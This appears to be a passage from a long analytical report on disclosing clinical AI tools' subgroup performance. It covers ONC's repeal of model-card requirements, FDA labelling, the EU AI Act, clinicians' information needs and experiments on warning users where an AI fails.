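In December 2025, ONC proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revising seven. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC's summary of the proposal, lists a revision that would "fully remove" the model card requirements, the agency's term for the source attributes. The law firm Reed Smith reported that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's wish to deregulate AI.

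TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports more than 6,400 public comments on the proposal, which covered much more than AI. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements unchanged. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the model cards to nutrition labels.

The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), followed on 28 October 2026. ONC gave way on many of its other proposals and removed only 14 criteria, but it went ahead with its plan to remove the model card requirements. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains that, from 28 December 2026, certified software no longer has to support source attributes or let users see and edit them. Developers also no longer have to carry out the risk management that HTI-1 required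 for predictive tools.

ONC's main argument was that clinicians rarely opened the cards. This is plausible, since a card could sit behind a link, but the evidence came from developers, who had an interest in the outcome because they had to pay for compliance. Low use is also weak evidence that the figures are unhelpful, because doctors who never open a card haven't tested whether it would improve their decisions.

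Some commenters replied that a hospital's purchasing, safety and governance teams were the cards' real readers, and Nonalgorithmic agrees. If a committee rejects a poor tool because of its source attributes, patients benefit even if no clinician has opened the card. This is a good argument for disclosure to hospitals, but it gives little support to the idea that clinicians will use a profile to judge individual outputs.

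ONC also argued that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools in health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. It says the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal safeguard for those tools.

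The repeal doesn't stop developers from publishing source attributes. ONC notes that developers may keep features it no longer requires, and a hospital can demand the same information in its contract. Large hospital systems can insist on this much more easily than small ones. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that commenters feared developers would reintroduce features dropped from certification as paid extras. ONC answered that customers were probably paying for them already and would now be able to see the price.

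Hospitals and clinicians also objected that they would have to do more of the vetting themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). The Stanford audit indicates how much work that can take. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule but has not committed to new disclosure requirements.

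### What device makers tell the FDA and the public

The FDA reviews AI tools that count as medical devices, which include most programs that read scans. The maker submits evidence to the agency and supplies labelling, which in American law includes the user manual. The agency also publishes a summary for many devices. The evidence usually includes subgroup results, but much less of that detail may appear in the summary or the manual.

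Some American rules require labelling to break down a tool's performance. For example, the regulation for radiological triage software, which moves urgent scans up the reading list, requires the maker to summarise its test results by relevant factors, such as disease stage and imaging equipment (21 CFR 892.2080). A radiologist with the manual can look up these results, but the regulation doesn't require them to appear beside the tool's output.

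In January 2025, the FDA proposed broader advice in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which has an appendix on designing for transparency, an example model card and an example public summary that contains a model card. The document is a draft marked "Not for Implementation", and even a final version would only recommend, not require, that makers include a model card. The FDA put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, and *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described the document as a draft in May 2026.

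Software updates can make the performance figures on a label out of date. A maker can agree a plan with the FDA for future changes to a device. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the maker of an approved device can then make those changes without a supplementary application, as long as the device remains safe and effective. The plan includes requirements for labelling or for notifying users. A hospital may therefore learn that its figures describe an old version, but a notice of a change is less useful than new results for each group.

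Windecker and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed the FDA's public records for 903 devices. They found a clinical performance study for 505 of them (56%). Of these, 145 had data by sex (16% of all 903 devices) and 117 had information on age groups (13% of all 903).

*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) covered the public summaries of 692 devices. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 81.6% did not report their ages. These figures measure how often the summaries described the participants, not how often they reported the tool's performance for each group. But a summary that omits race and ethnicity can't report accuracy by either, so at most 3.6% could have done so.

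Both reviews probably underestimate how much testing the makers did. A company may have given the FDA a full breakdown, or printed one in the manual, but left it out of the public summary. The counts also include older devices from before regulators paid much attention to subgroups. The counts are therefore better evidence of what an outsider can learn than of what the FDA knew when it authorised a device. For a hospital comparing products without access to the manuals, the public record is often a poor guide to where each one performs badly.

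### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act comes closer to a general requirement for performance profiles. Under Article 13, providers (the companies that put high-risk AI systems on the market) must supply instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also describe, "when appropriate, its performance regarding specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the system is meant to be used.

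A provider will have some freedom to decide when a breakdown is appropriate and which groups to include. The article is stricter about known problems, since the instructions must cover foreseeable circumstances that may create risks to health. If the maker of the invented tool knew that it missed more disease in patients with implants, the maker would find it hard to justify leaving that out of the instructions.

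The information goes to the "deployer", the organisation or person using the system professionally, which in a hospital will normally be the hospital itself. Other articles require deployers to assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence and training, and require providers to design it so that those people can understand its limitations. A hospital would struggle to meet its obligation if it didn't share the instructions with those people, but the Act doesn't prescribe a label for each clinician to read.

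The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, it has postponed them to 2 August 2028. Annex I includes the EU's medical device rules, so the later date applies to AI devices that need an independent assessment before sale. Until then, those rules govern what the instructions contain.

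### From the hospital to the clinician

Suppose the maker of the hypothetical tool tested it on patients with implants and gave the FDA the results. The public summary might report only the aggregate figures, while the hospital might receive the full breakdown in the manual. The radiologist deciding whether to reread a scan might see only whether the tool flagged it. She would then not know about the weakness, even though the maker had disclosed it to the FDA and the hospital.

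Sendak and colleagues quote the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who observes that it is easy to publish information but hard to make sure that the people who need it can find it, understand it and judge whether it is sound. A radiologist who opened the manual would still have to find the relevant table, see that negative outputs are the problem and work out what this means for her patient.

A hospital committee could do that work once for everybody. Sendak and colleagues suggest that a group like the committees that oversee medicines should approve both the model and its label. For the invented tool, the committee's most useful contribution might be one warning: "In patients with a metal implant, a negative result does not rule out disease. About 14% of those cleared were ill." A radiologist can recognise these patients and act on the warning without knowing what an AUC is.

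The committee would have to recalculate the 14% for its own patients. At a hospital where the disease is less common among people with implants, the true figure would be lower, and a radiologist who read 14% would worry more than she should.

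## What clinicians ask to know and what they understand

Clinicians usually give clear answers when researchers ask what they want to know about an AI tool. There is much less evidence on whether they can interpret that information, and even less on whether they look at it while treating patients.

### What clinicians ask for

*Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians worked at academic medical centres or a specialised institute, and all had come across AI tools in their work. After some open questions, each participant read and commented on three descriptions of the same prediction model, one at a time: a Model Card, a Model Facts label and a summary that followed TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for researchers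 who publish such models.

Participants liked the Model Card least and the first page of the Model Facts label most. One clinician thought Model Facts was enough for using a model in the clinic but preferred the TRIPOD-AI version for background. These preferences are weak evidence about which content works best. Everyone saw the formats in the same order, which may have affected their opinions. The researchers also deliberately used bullet points in one format, a table in another and continuous text in another, so participants may have been judging the layout rather than the content.

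The interviews produced four themes. Clinicians wanted to know which patients' data the model was trained on, how well it performed, in terms relevant to treatment, and when they should not use it. The fourth theme was presentation: they wanted this information in the software they already use, without developers' jargon.

Clinicians asked their most detailed questions about training data. They wanted to know where the data came from, how many patients it covered and who had been left out. Several saw the importance of class imbalance once the TRIPOD-AI example mentioned it, although they found the wording too technical. One asked whether a model trained only on cancer patients at one lymph-node stage would suit a patient at the next stage. Clinicians discussing a surgical risk calculator in *Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools* also wanted to know how it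 was built and in which populations it had been studied.

These are sensible questions, but their answers indicate performance only indirectly. The invented tool could have been trained on thousands of patients with implants and still miss 30% of those who are ill, because metal can obscure the scan. One Dutch clinician wanted to know the number of patients to estimate how good the model was. A large training set often helps, but the certainty of a performance figure depends on how many patients were in the test.

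None of the four themes includes clinicians asking for performance by patient group, which is the main content of a profile. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 16 interviews in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* and quote an AI expert who said that doctors know a higher AUC is better, but that most of them probably think the figure applies to every patient. If the expert is right, some clinicians don't ask for subgroup results because they don't realise that the average can mislead them.

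Pathologists who had seen an AI at work asked for something closer to a profile. In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions for prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know the AI's strengths and limitations before they started using it, and what its designers had optimised it to do. They also asked about its "point of view", such as whether it tended to grade cancers severely or leniently.

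They compared this with what they learn about colleagues they ask for a second opinion. A pathologist who knows that a colleague tends to grade high can adjust for that, and could do the same with an AI. The Dutch clinicians commented only on documents about an unfamiliar model, which may be why they asked more about its origins than about its tendencies.

### Disagreement over blocks and pop-ups

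The Dutch participants agreed that warnings should be specific, and AI experts admitted that developers often fill in these sections too vaguely. Developers may not know which mistakes matter clinically, so the experts wanted clinicians to help write the warnings.

AI experts and clinicians disagreed about how forcefully software should apply a warning. Some AI experts thought it safest to restrict what a user can enter, or to block predictions for patients outside the model's intended group. Some clinicians wanted to decide for themselves whether to use the model for those patients. One pointed out that some people in their sixties function like people over 70, while some 72-year-olds are fitter than their age suggests. Clinicians were also divided on pop-ups, a milder alternative, because they already see so many that they might not read another.

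Software that refused patients over 75 might not prevent its use for them, because a doctor could enter a younger age. In the reanalysis, one clinician described entering an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old to see how a more vital patient would respond to the treatment. Mingels and colleagues describe such experiments as a way for clinicians to learn how a tool behaves. The experiments show how much the prediction depends on age, but they can't show whether either prediction is correct.

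These interviews are better at identifying possible needs than at showing how common they are. The team invited 26 clinicians through professional contacts and LinkedIn, but only eight took part, and another eight declined for lack of time. Many participants said they were intrigued by AI, but that they or their colleagues would not have time to read about a model. The study therefore probably overestimates how much detail a typical clinician wants. Mingels and colleagues suspect that some clinicians knew too little about AI to describe their needs fully.

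### What clinicians can interpret

The clinicians said they were familiar with performance measures, but they had trouble judging the values. One could work out what a measure meant each time but could not immediately tell whether the value was good. Another rightly objected that a model with an AUC of 0.88 may still have the wrong balance of sensitivity and specificity for the question at hand.

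Clinicians also wanted to know when an output was "good enough" to base a treatment decision on. Sensitivity and specificity are more useful for judging this than the AUC, but no performance measure is enough on its own. A tool that misses 8% of cases might be accurate enough to set the order in which radiologists read scans but much too inaccurate to decide which patients can go home.

Mingels and colleagues cite a study by Frey and colleagues in which participants did not understand the Model Facts label or its table of performance and validation results. At an interdisciplinary workshop, 24 people worked through the documentation for a sepsis model and understood 65% of it on average. Jargon, unexplained abbreviations and densely packed figures caused much of the trouble. The group was small and mixed, so 65% is not an estimate for doctors, but the study suggests that even a label designed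 for clinicians needs testing on its readers.

Knowing what a term means is also easier than reasoning with it. In *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*, Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues (2014) asked 61 doctors and medical students at a Boston hospital about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test for it with a false positive rate of 5%. They had to give the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. The answer is about 2%, because among 1,000 people the test would flag about 50 who are well and at most one who is ill. Of the 61, 14 answered correctly, and the most common answer was 95%.

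Counts make such problems easier. Group B of the invented tool shows the difference:

- **Percentages:** 30% of patients with implants have the disease. The tool has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%.
- **Natural frequencies:** Of 1,000 patients with implants, 300 have the disease, and the tool flags 210 of them. Of the 700 who are well, it flags 140.

Both versions give the reader enough information to work out how likely a flagged patient is to be ill. Working it out from the percentages means multiplying each error rate by the right share of patients and then combining the results, whereas a reader given the counts only has to add 210 and 140 to see that 210 of the 350 flagged patients are ill.

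Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences*, gave 48 German physicians four diagnostic problems each. The physicians got 10% of the answers right when the problems used probabilities and 46% when they used natural frequencies. The change of wording helped a lot, although the physicians still got more than half the answers wrong with natural frequencies.

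The counts help because they all come from the same 1,000 patients. Replacing percentages with phrases such as "7 in 10" is not enough. A label might report that the tool flags 7 in 10 patients who are ill and 2 in 10 who are well, but leave out how many patients are ill. The reader then still has to factor in the prevalence and do the harder calculation.

The doctors were given written problems that supplied every number they needed, so the results don't show how well doctors interpret a test when they also know the patient. Software could also do the arithmetic and show clinicians that 60% of flagged patients with implants are ill, so they would have less need for natural frequencies.

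Google researchers found a different problem when they wrote training materials for an AI that grades prostate biopsies. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) reports that pathologists could not use the AI's precision and recall (other names for positive predictive value and sensitivity) to decide how to work with it. One reason was that, like the dermatologists in the web experiment, they did not know their own error rates on the same kinds of case.

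The pathologists also wanted to know how well the AI performed on cases they found hard, such as biopsies with crushed tissue. The team could not tell them at first, because nobody had labelled those cases. The team added the labels later, mainly to improve the AI, and could then also use them to describe the AI's weaknesses.

The team had meanwhile compared the AI with unaided pathologists and found that it was particularly good at separating grade group 1 from grade group 2. The team therefore advised pathologists who were unsure between the two to consider the AI's suggestion carefully if it chose group 1, to avoid grading the cancer too high. The advice contains no numbers, and it starts from the pathologist's own doubt, which she can recognise during a case.

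### What clinicians consult at work

There is little direct evidence on how often clinicians read or remember the information they are given about AI tools. The developers who told ONC that clinicians rarely opened model cards had a stake in the issue. The Dutch clinicians similarly predicted that colleagues would skip references and forget disclaimers. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a qualitative study from a European research network, found that clinicians lack the training, the time and the relevant information from manufacturers to check tools themselves.

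The Google study gives some idea of how much people retain. Twenty pathologists read the training materials, graded biopsies with and without the AI over eight weeks, and received a short summary of the materials each week. At the end, 17 completed a survey about what they had found memorable or useful. Nine mentioned the advice about grade groups 1 and 2, and several called it the most useful thing in the materials. The other eight did not mention it, even though they had received it every week. One participant said it would have been a good idea to reread the materials after a couple of weeks.

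Those who mentioned the advice also graded more accurately when they had the AI:

| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the advice | 71% | 78% |
| Did not mention it | 69% | 72% |

Cai and colleagues made this comparison after the study ended and say that it can't establish cause. The two groups were about equally accurate without the AI, so general skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But pathologists who remembered the advice may have paid closer attention to everything about the AI. All the participants received the materials, so there was no comparison group without them. The researchers also worked for the company that built the AI.

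The Dutch participants' solution to the shortage of time is to present the information in layers. The software would show a short summary first and let clinicians open further detail, such as validation papers. This would suit both clinicians who want the detail and those with a patient waiting. Because many clinicians may never open the second layer, the choice of what goes in the first becomes much more important. For the invented tool, the first layer would have to include the weakness with implants, but the AUC could safely go further down.

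### Turning a table row into advice

The row for group B in a technical table might look like this:

| Subgroup | Patients | Prevalence | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal implant | 1,000 | 30% | 70% (65% to 75%) | 80% (77% to 83%) |

A hospital could rewrite it as one sentence: "If a patient has a metal implant and you had put the risk of disease above about 1 in 12, order the further test even if the tool clears the scan."

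The 1 in 12 figure comes from the likelihood ratio and the costs in the earlier example. In group B, a negative output multiplies the odds of disease by 0.375, which lowers a risk of 1 in 12 to about 1 in 30. The further test is worthwhile when the risk is above 1 in 30, so patients who start above 1 in 12 should still have it after a negative output.

Unlike a warning that 14% of cleared patients were ill, the sentence starts from the clinician's own estimate of the patient's risk, so the hospital doesn't have to rewrite it when the disease becomes more or less common. But she needs to have a number in mind. The wording "if you suspected disease" would be easier to apply, though two radiologists might take it to mean quite different risks.

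The rewriting removes the confidence interval for sensitivity, but this hardly matters because any value within it would put the cut-off between about 1 in 14 and 1 in 10. The sentence also doesn't cover positive outputs, which is more serious. A radiologist who remembered only this advice might immediately treat a flagged patient who has an implant, when the full figures could favour a further test first.

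The cut-off in the sentence is also based on an unstated judgment that a missed case is 30 times as bad as the further test. If a department thought it was only 10 times as bad, the cut-off would rise to almost 1 in 4. A doctor given only the sentence accepts somebody else's view of the harms, probably without knowing it, whereas the table would let her apply her own.

The row and the sentence don't show whether radiologists miss the same patients as the tool. If they do, 1 in 12 is too high a cut-off. To write better advice, the hospital would need to test its radiologists and the tool on the same scans, much as Google's team compared pathologists with its AI before advising pathologists on grade groups 1 and 2.

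## Experiments on telling people where an AI tool fails

Warning radiologists that an AI tool may fail on patients with implants helps only if it improves their decisions. Most experiments on this question recruited lay people online. One tested eight radiologists, but the researchers gave them overall accuracy figures, not broken down by type of patient. The results on warnings about specific weaknesses come from lay people judging things like hotel reviews, photographs and exam questions.

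### Which weaknesses people learn by themselves

People who use a tool for long enough form a mental model of when it is right and when it fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied which patterns of error people can learn this way. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to play a game set on an assembly line. Objects of various shapes, sizes and colours went past, and an AI called Marvin judged whether each was defective. The worker could accept Marvin's judgment or press a button to compute the correct one.

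Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgment from Marvin, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for pressing the button. Accepting therefore made money on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers set the rule for defects at random, so workers could not spot defects themselves and could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. They got feedback after every object.

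In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. The worker took about 45 rounds to realise that the colour made no difference.

Simple error patterns were easier to learn. Workers earned more when Marvin's errors all fell on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when they fell on two, such as red squares and small circles. Workers generally earned less when the objects had more features.

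Workers also did better when Marvin's errors were more predictable. In three versions of the game, Marvin was always right outside its weak spot and wrong on 70%, 85% or 100% of the objects inside it. The share of workers who made the best choice rose as these games went on. In a fourth version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects inside the weak spot and 15% of those outside it. Only about half the workers made the best choice in that version, and they hardly improved.

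These results probably overstate how well people learn. Bansal and colleagues had 25 workers in each version and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam, which would also have removed honest workers who never found the pattern. In the fourth version, workers also had less reason to look for the pattern, because accepting Marvin's judgment outside the weak spot earned them 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents in the other versions.

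The invented tool's weakness is simple because it depends on one feature, but it is much less predictable than any of Marvin's. The tool is wrong for 23% of patients with implants and 8% of the rest. A radiologist also has to wait to learn which outputs were wrong, and she never finds out for many patients the tool cleared. She is therefore unlikely to discover the weakness from experience, which is a good reason to tell her about it.

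Bansal and colleagues instead conclude that developers should build tools whose errors are easy to learn, even if the tools are slightly less accurate. They also want developers to avoid updates that introduce errors where users have learned to trust the tool.

### Naming the weakness on screen

A developer who already knows the pattern can simply describe it. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong set out three principles for their behaviour descriptions:

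- **Actionable:** the description helps the user decide whether to override the AI and what to answer instead.
- **Simple:** it is short and easy to remember. This principle draws on Bansal and colleagues' results.
- **Significant:** it covers a weakness that is common or has serious consequences, because people start to ignore messages that appear all the time.

Descriptions of where an AI tool fails may be useful while developers work on a fix, which could need data that are hard to get or cause new errors elsewhere.

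To test the idea, they recruited 225 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. Each worker did one of three tasks, and each task had two weak groups:

| Task | Weak group where the AI was 40% accurate | Weak group where the AI was 20% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Fewer than 50 words | More than three exclamation marks |
| Sorting satellite images into ten types | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
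| Identifying birds from ten species | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

The researchers simulated the AI to control its errors. Every worker judged 30 items. Twenty were ordinary items, on which the AI was 95% accurate, and five came from each of the two weak groups. A third of the workers had no AI. Another third saw the AI's answers and read that it was 90% accurate. The rest got the same information, plus a description on each of the ten weak items, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

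Workers with the AI and the descriptions were significantly more accurate than workers with no AI in two of the three tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 6 to 22 percentage points for reviews and 0 to 16 points for birds. On satellite images, workers were already about 90% accurate without help, and neither version of the AI made a significant difference.

Those comparisons mix the effect of the descriptions with the effect of having an AI at all. A fairer test compares workers who had the AI and descriptions with workers who had only the AI. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between these groups in any task, but with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

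### Where the gains came from

Cabrera and colleagues expected the descriptions to help mainly on the weak items, but the descriptions helped in only one of the six weak groups, the woodpeckers. Workers who saw the AI's answers without descriptions did significantly worse on these birds than workers with no AI, because they accepted its mistakes. Workers who also saw the descriptions avoided this harm. This is the study's clearest evidence that naming a weakness can help, although the descriptions only prevented errors that the AI's answers would otherwise have caused.

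In the fake-review task, the descriptions made no significant difference on either group of reviews where the AI performed poorly. This is odd because each review was either genuine or fake, so a worker who reversed the AI's answer on all ten reviews in these groups would have got seven right. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that workers did not know what to do with the information. Readers may therefore not know how to act on a description even when a statistician would.

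Much of the improvement came from the 20 ordinary items, which had no description. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that when people know where an AI fails, they rely on it more elsewhere. On ordinary reviews, the gain over having no AI was between 3 and 24 percentage points with the AI alone and between 10 and 31 points with descriptions. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two ranges overlap widely and the difference between the two groups of workers was not significant.

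If this is right, a radiologist who reads a warning about implants may look less closely at other patients whom the tool has cleared. For the invented tool, that would be reasonable, since only about 1% of those patients are ill. But if the tool had a second weakness that nobody had found, the warning about the first could make her more likely to miss it.

Workers who saw descriptions trusted the AI about as much as those who did not, found it about as helpful and were about as willing to use it again. The descriptions may have taken time to become useful. Among workers who saw them, accuracy rose by about 0.6 percentage points per item for reviews and 0.3 for birds. Cabrera and colleagues had not planned this analysis and treat it as exploratory.

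### How far the result carries over to a clinic

The workers had read that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 22 of the 30 items (73%). Cabrera and colleagues argue that this does not affect their comparisons because both groups with an AI read the same figure. But the descriptions gave one group a reason to doubt that figure, while the other had to infer from the AI's mistakes that it was too high. Some of the descriptions' benefit may therefore have come from correcting a misleading figure.

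The descriptions also appeared on the items they applied to, so workers never had to recognise a weak case themselves. The experiment therefore did not test the fourth premise of the argument for profiles. A radiologist who read a warning about implants last month has to remember it and notice the implant. If the patient's record lists the implant, software could show her the warning or withhold the tool's output, a design called selective prediction.

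The simulated weaknesses were also extreme. Users should overrule an AI that is right 20% of the time, but the invented tool is right for 77% of patients with implants. The radiologist should respond more subtly, by checking some of its outputs more carefully instead of ignoring them.

Cabrera and colleagues point out that experts may notice more of an AI's failures than these workers did and may be less influenced by descriptions. The satellite task supports this, because workers who were good at it corrected the AI's mistakes without being warned. A profile may therefore add little where clinicians can already see the error. It can help more where they could do better than the tool but would normally accept its answer, as with the woodpeckers.

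### Learning rules for when to rely on an AI

A behaviour description tells users how well the AI does, but they still have to compare that with their own ability. Clinicians often cannot make this comparison, as the dermatologists in the web experiment and Google's pathologists showed. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) developed a method that makes the comparison for users and teaches them the resulting rules, such as "ignore the AI on highways at night".

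The method works in five steps:

1. People do the task without the AI and then with it. The researchers record their answers and whether they chose to use the AI's.
2. For each case, a program works out the better choice. Relying on the AI is better if the AI was right and the person was wrong. Otherwise the program marks the case as one where the person should ignore the AI.
3. The program turns each case and the AI's output into a list of numbers, as slice discovery programs do with images. It then searches for regions of similar cases in which people would do better if they followed a fixed rule.
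4. A language model describes each region in words.
5. New users learn the rules through a series of short lessons.

In the third step, a case belongs to a region if it lies close enough to the region's centre:

$$\lVert w \circ (e - c) \rVert < \gamma$$

Here *e* is the list of numbers for the case and the AI's output, *c* is the centre of the region and *γ* is its radius. The weights *w* make some of the numbers count more than others. The program looks for regions with the largest gain:

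$$G = \sum_{i \in \text{region}} \left( \ell_i^{\text{habit}} - \ell_i^{\text{rule}} \right)$$

The loss *ℓ* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If people made 30 mistakes in a region by following their usual habits and would have made 18 by following the rule, the gain is 12. The researchers can also set a minimum and maximum size for each region, and a minimum share of its cases for which the same choice is better.

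This search has a different aim from slice discovery programs such as DOMINO, which look for clusters of the AI's errors. If people already ignore the AI in a region where it is often wrong, a rule telling them to ignore it doesn't help. A hospital that used this approach would warn radiologists only about weaknesses they were not already handling well, so there would be fewer warnings and each would be more likely to change a decision.

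### Putting a region into words

Students in Johnson and colleagues' study often described clusters of errors incorrectly, and a language model can make the same mistake. Mozannar and colleagues try to prevent this by showing the language model cases from both inside and outside the region. After each draft, the program finds the case outside the region that best fits the description and the case inside that fits it worst. The language model then revises the description to account for both.

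In the paper's example, the region contains pictures of empty highways at night. The first description mentions highways, night and weather but not the lack of traffic, because the captions mention cars only when there are some. The program then finds a picture from outside the region, a busy city street at night, that also fits the description. Two rounds later, the description includes the phrase "clear and uncongested highway".

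The regions themselves may still be wrong. The researchers tested the search on data in which they had planted regions where either the AI or a simulated person did badly. They compared the discovered regions with the planted ones using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. The search scored 0.41 on exam questions but only 0.06 and 0.08 on two sets of images, which is close to chance. It did better than DOMINO on all three.

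### What the lessons achieved

Mozannar and colleagues taught the rules to lay people on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. In each lesson, the learner first answered one case from a region with the AI's help and found out whether they and the AI had been right. They then saw the rule for the whole region, its description, figures for human and AI accuracy there, and more examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons whose cases they had got wrong.

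In one task, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred pictures taken from a car. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, a language model that explained each answer in a sentence. The researchers recruited about 50 people per group for the traffic-light task. Some participants also saw on-screen recommendations to use or ignore the AI's answer.

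| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, after lessons and with recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI and recommendations, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI, after practice without rules | 80.4% | Not tested |

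On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points over using the AI without them. People who had taken the lessons also did better than the AI alone or people alone. On exam questions, the lessons had no effect. GPT-3.5 was about 20 points better than the participants, and with its help they already did slightly better than it did alone, so the lessons had little left to improve. Mozannar and colleagues also think that the model's explanations were convincing enough to work against the lessons.

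On-screen recommendations did not significantly improve accuracy in either task. On exam questions, people who saw recommendations but had no lessons scored about 5 points lower than people who had neither, although this difference could be due to chance. They also took about six seconds longer per question.

It is less clear that the rules themselves caused the improvement on traffic lights. Another group practised on example pictures with feedback on whether they were right, but saw no rules or descriptions. They scored 80.4%, 2.2 points less than the group with the full lessons. The standard error of that difference is about 1.9 points, so chance could easily explain it. Mozannar and colleagues argue that the benefit came from more than familiarity with the task, because practice alone did not produce a significant gain, but that doesn't establish that the full lessons were better than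 practice.

Before starting, all participants, including the comparison group, read a card similar to a performance profile. It gave overall human and AI accuracy and listed subgroups on which the AI did unusually well or badly. The experiment therefore measured what lessons add to a profile. On traffic lights, people who had read the card scored slightly lower with the AI than without it. This casts doubt on the idea that clinicians can read a profile once and then use a tool well, but the experiment can't show whether the card helped, because every group saw it.

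A hospital could run similar lessons using old scans with confirmed diagnoses. Radiologists would read a few scans of patients with implants, then learn which diagnoses the tool had missed and how often they had missed the same ones. Unlike a printed profile, this would teach them about their own errors as well as the tool's.

### Overall accuracy, performance charts and fairness figures

Other researchers gave people different information about an AI. In Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, it was the overall accuracy of an AI that helped them detect lies. People planning meals for diabetes saw a chart comparing their own performance with the AI's in an experiment by Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*. For parole decisions, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, displayed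 figures for the AI's ethnic bias. The radiologists took part in a study of prostate scans by Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*

| Task | Who took part | Information | Level | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie detection | 545 lay people | The AI's accuracy | Aggregate | Final accuracy of 44% instead of 38% with a mediocre AI, no significant difference with a poor or good one |
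| Meal planning | 108 participants, 18 of whom saw the chart | Own and AI performance over time | Aggregate | No significant gain in accuracy (p = 0.092) |
| Parole | 48 lay people | The AI's ethnic bias | By subgroup | Significantly less bias than people alone, marginally less than with the AI alone |
| Prostate MRI | 8 radiologists | Own, AI and combined performance | Aggregate | AUC of 0.711 before feedback and 0.708 after it, on the same 50 cases |

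The lie-detection study used transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show from the 1950s in which three contestants claimed to be the same person. Participants read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw the guesses of GPT-4, another language model, and could change their own to match. The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five, and they told about half the participants how many.

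| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI's guess: not told / told | Final accuracy: not told / told |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% / 14% | 26% / 25% |
| 40% | 24% / 17% | 38% / 44% |
| 60% | 25% / 23% | 48% / 46% |

People who did not know the AI's accuracy relied on it about equally whether that accuracy was high or low. On average, they expected it to be right 60% of the time. People who knew its accuracy was lower than this relied on it less, so even a single overall accuracy figure can correct expectations that are too high.

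Bhattacharya and colleagues emphasise that, with the worst AI, participants who did not know its accuracy ended up 5 percentage points less accurate than their own first guesses, while those who did know stayed about level. But both groups finished with almost the same accuracy, because the informed group had started about 6 points lower, a difference the researchers did not find significant. This makes the benefit of disclosure less certain than the comparison with first guesses suggests. The result for the mediocre AI is stronger, because the informed group also finished significantly more accurate than the uninformed group.

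Participants who were told the AI's accuracy still switched to the worst AI's guess in 14% of cases, although choosing one of the three contestants at random would have been right more often. They also had better information than a clinical label gives, because the figure they saw was the AI's accuracy on exactly the five transcripts they were judging.

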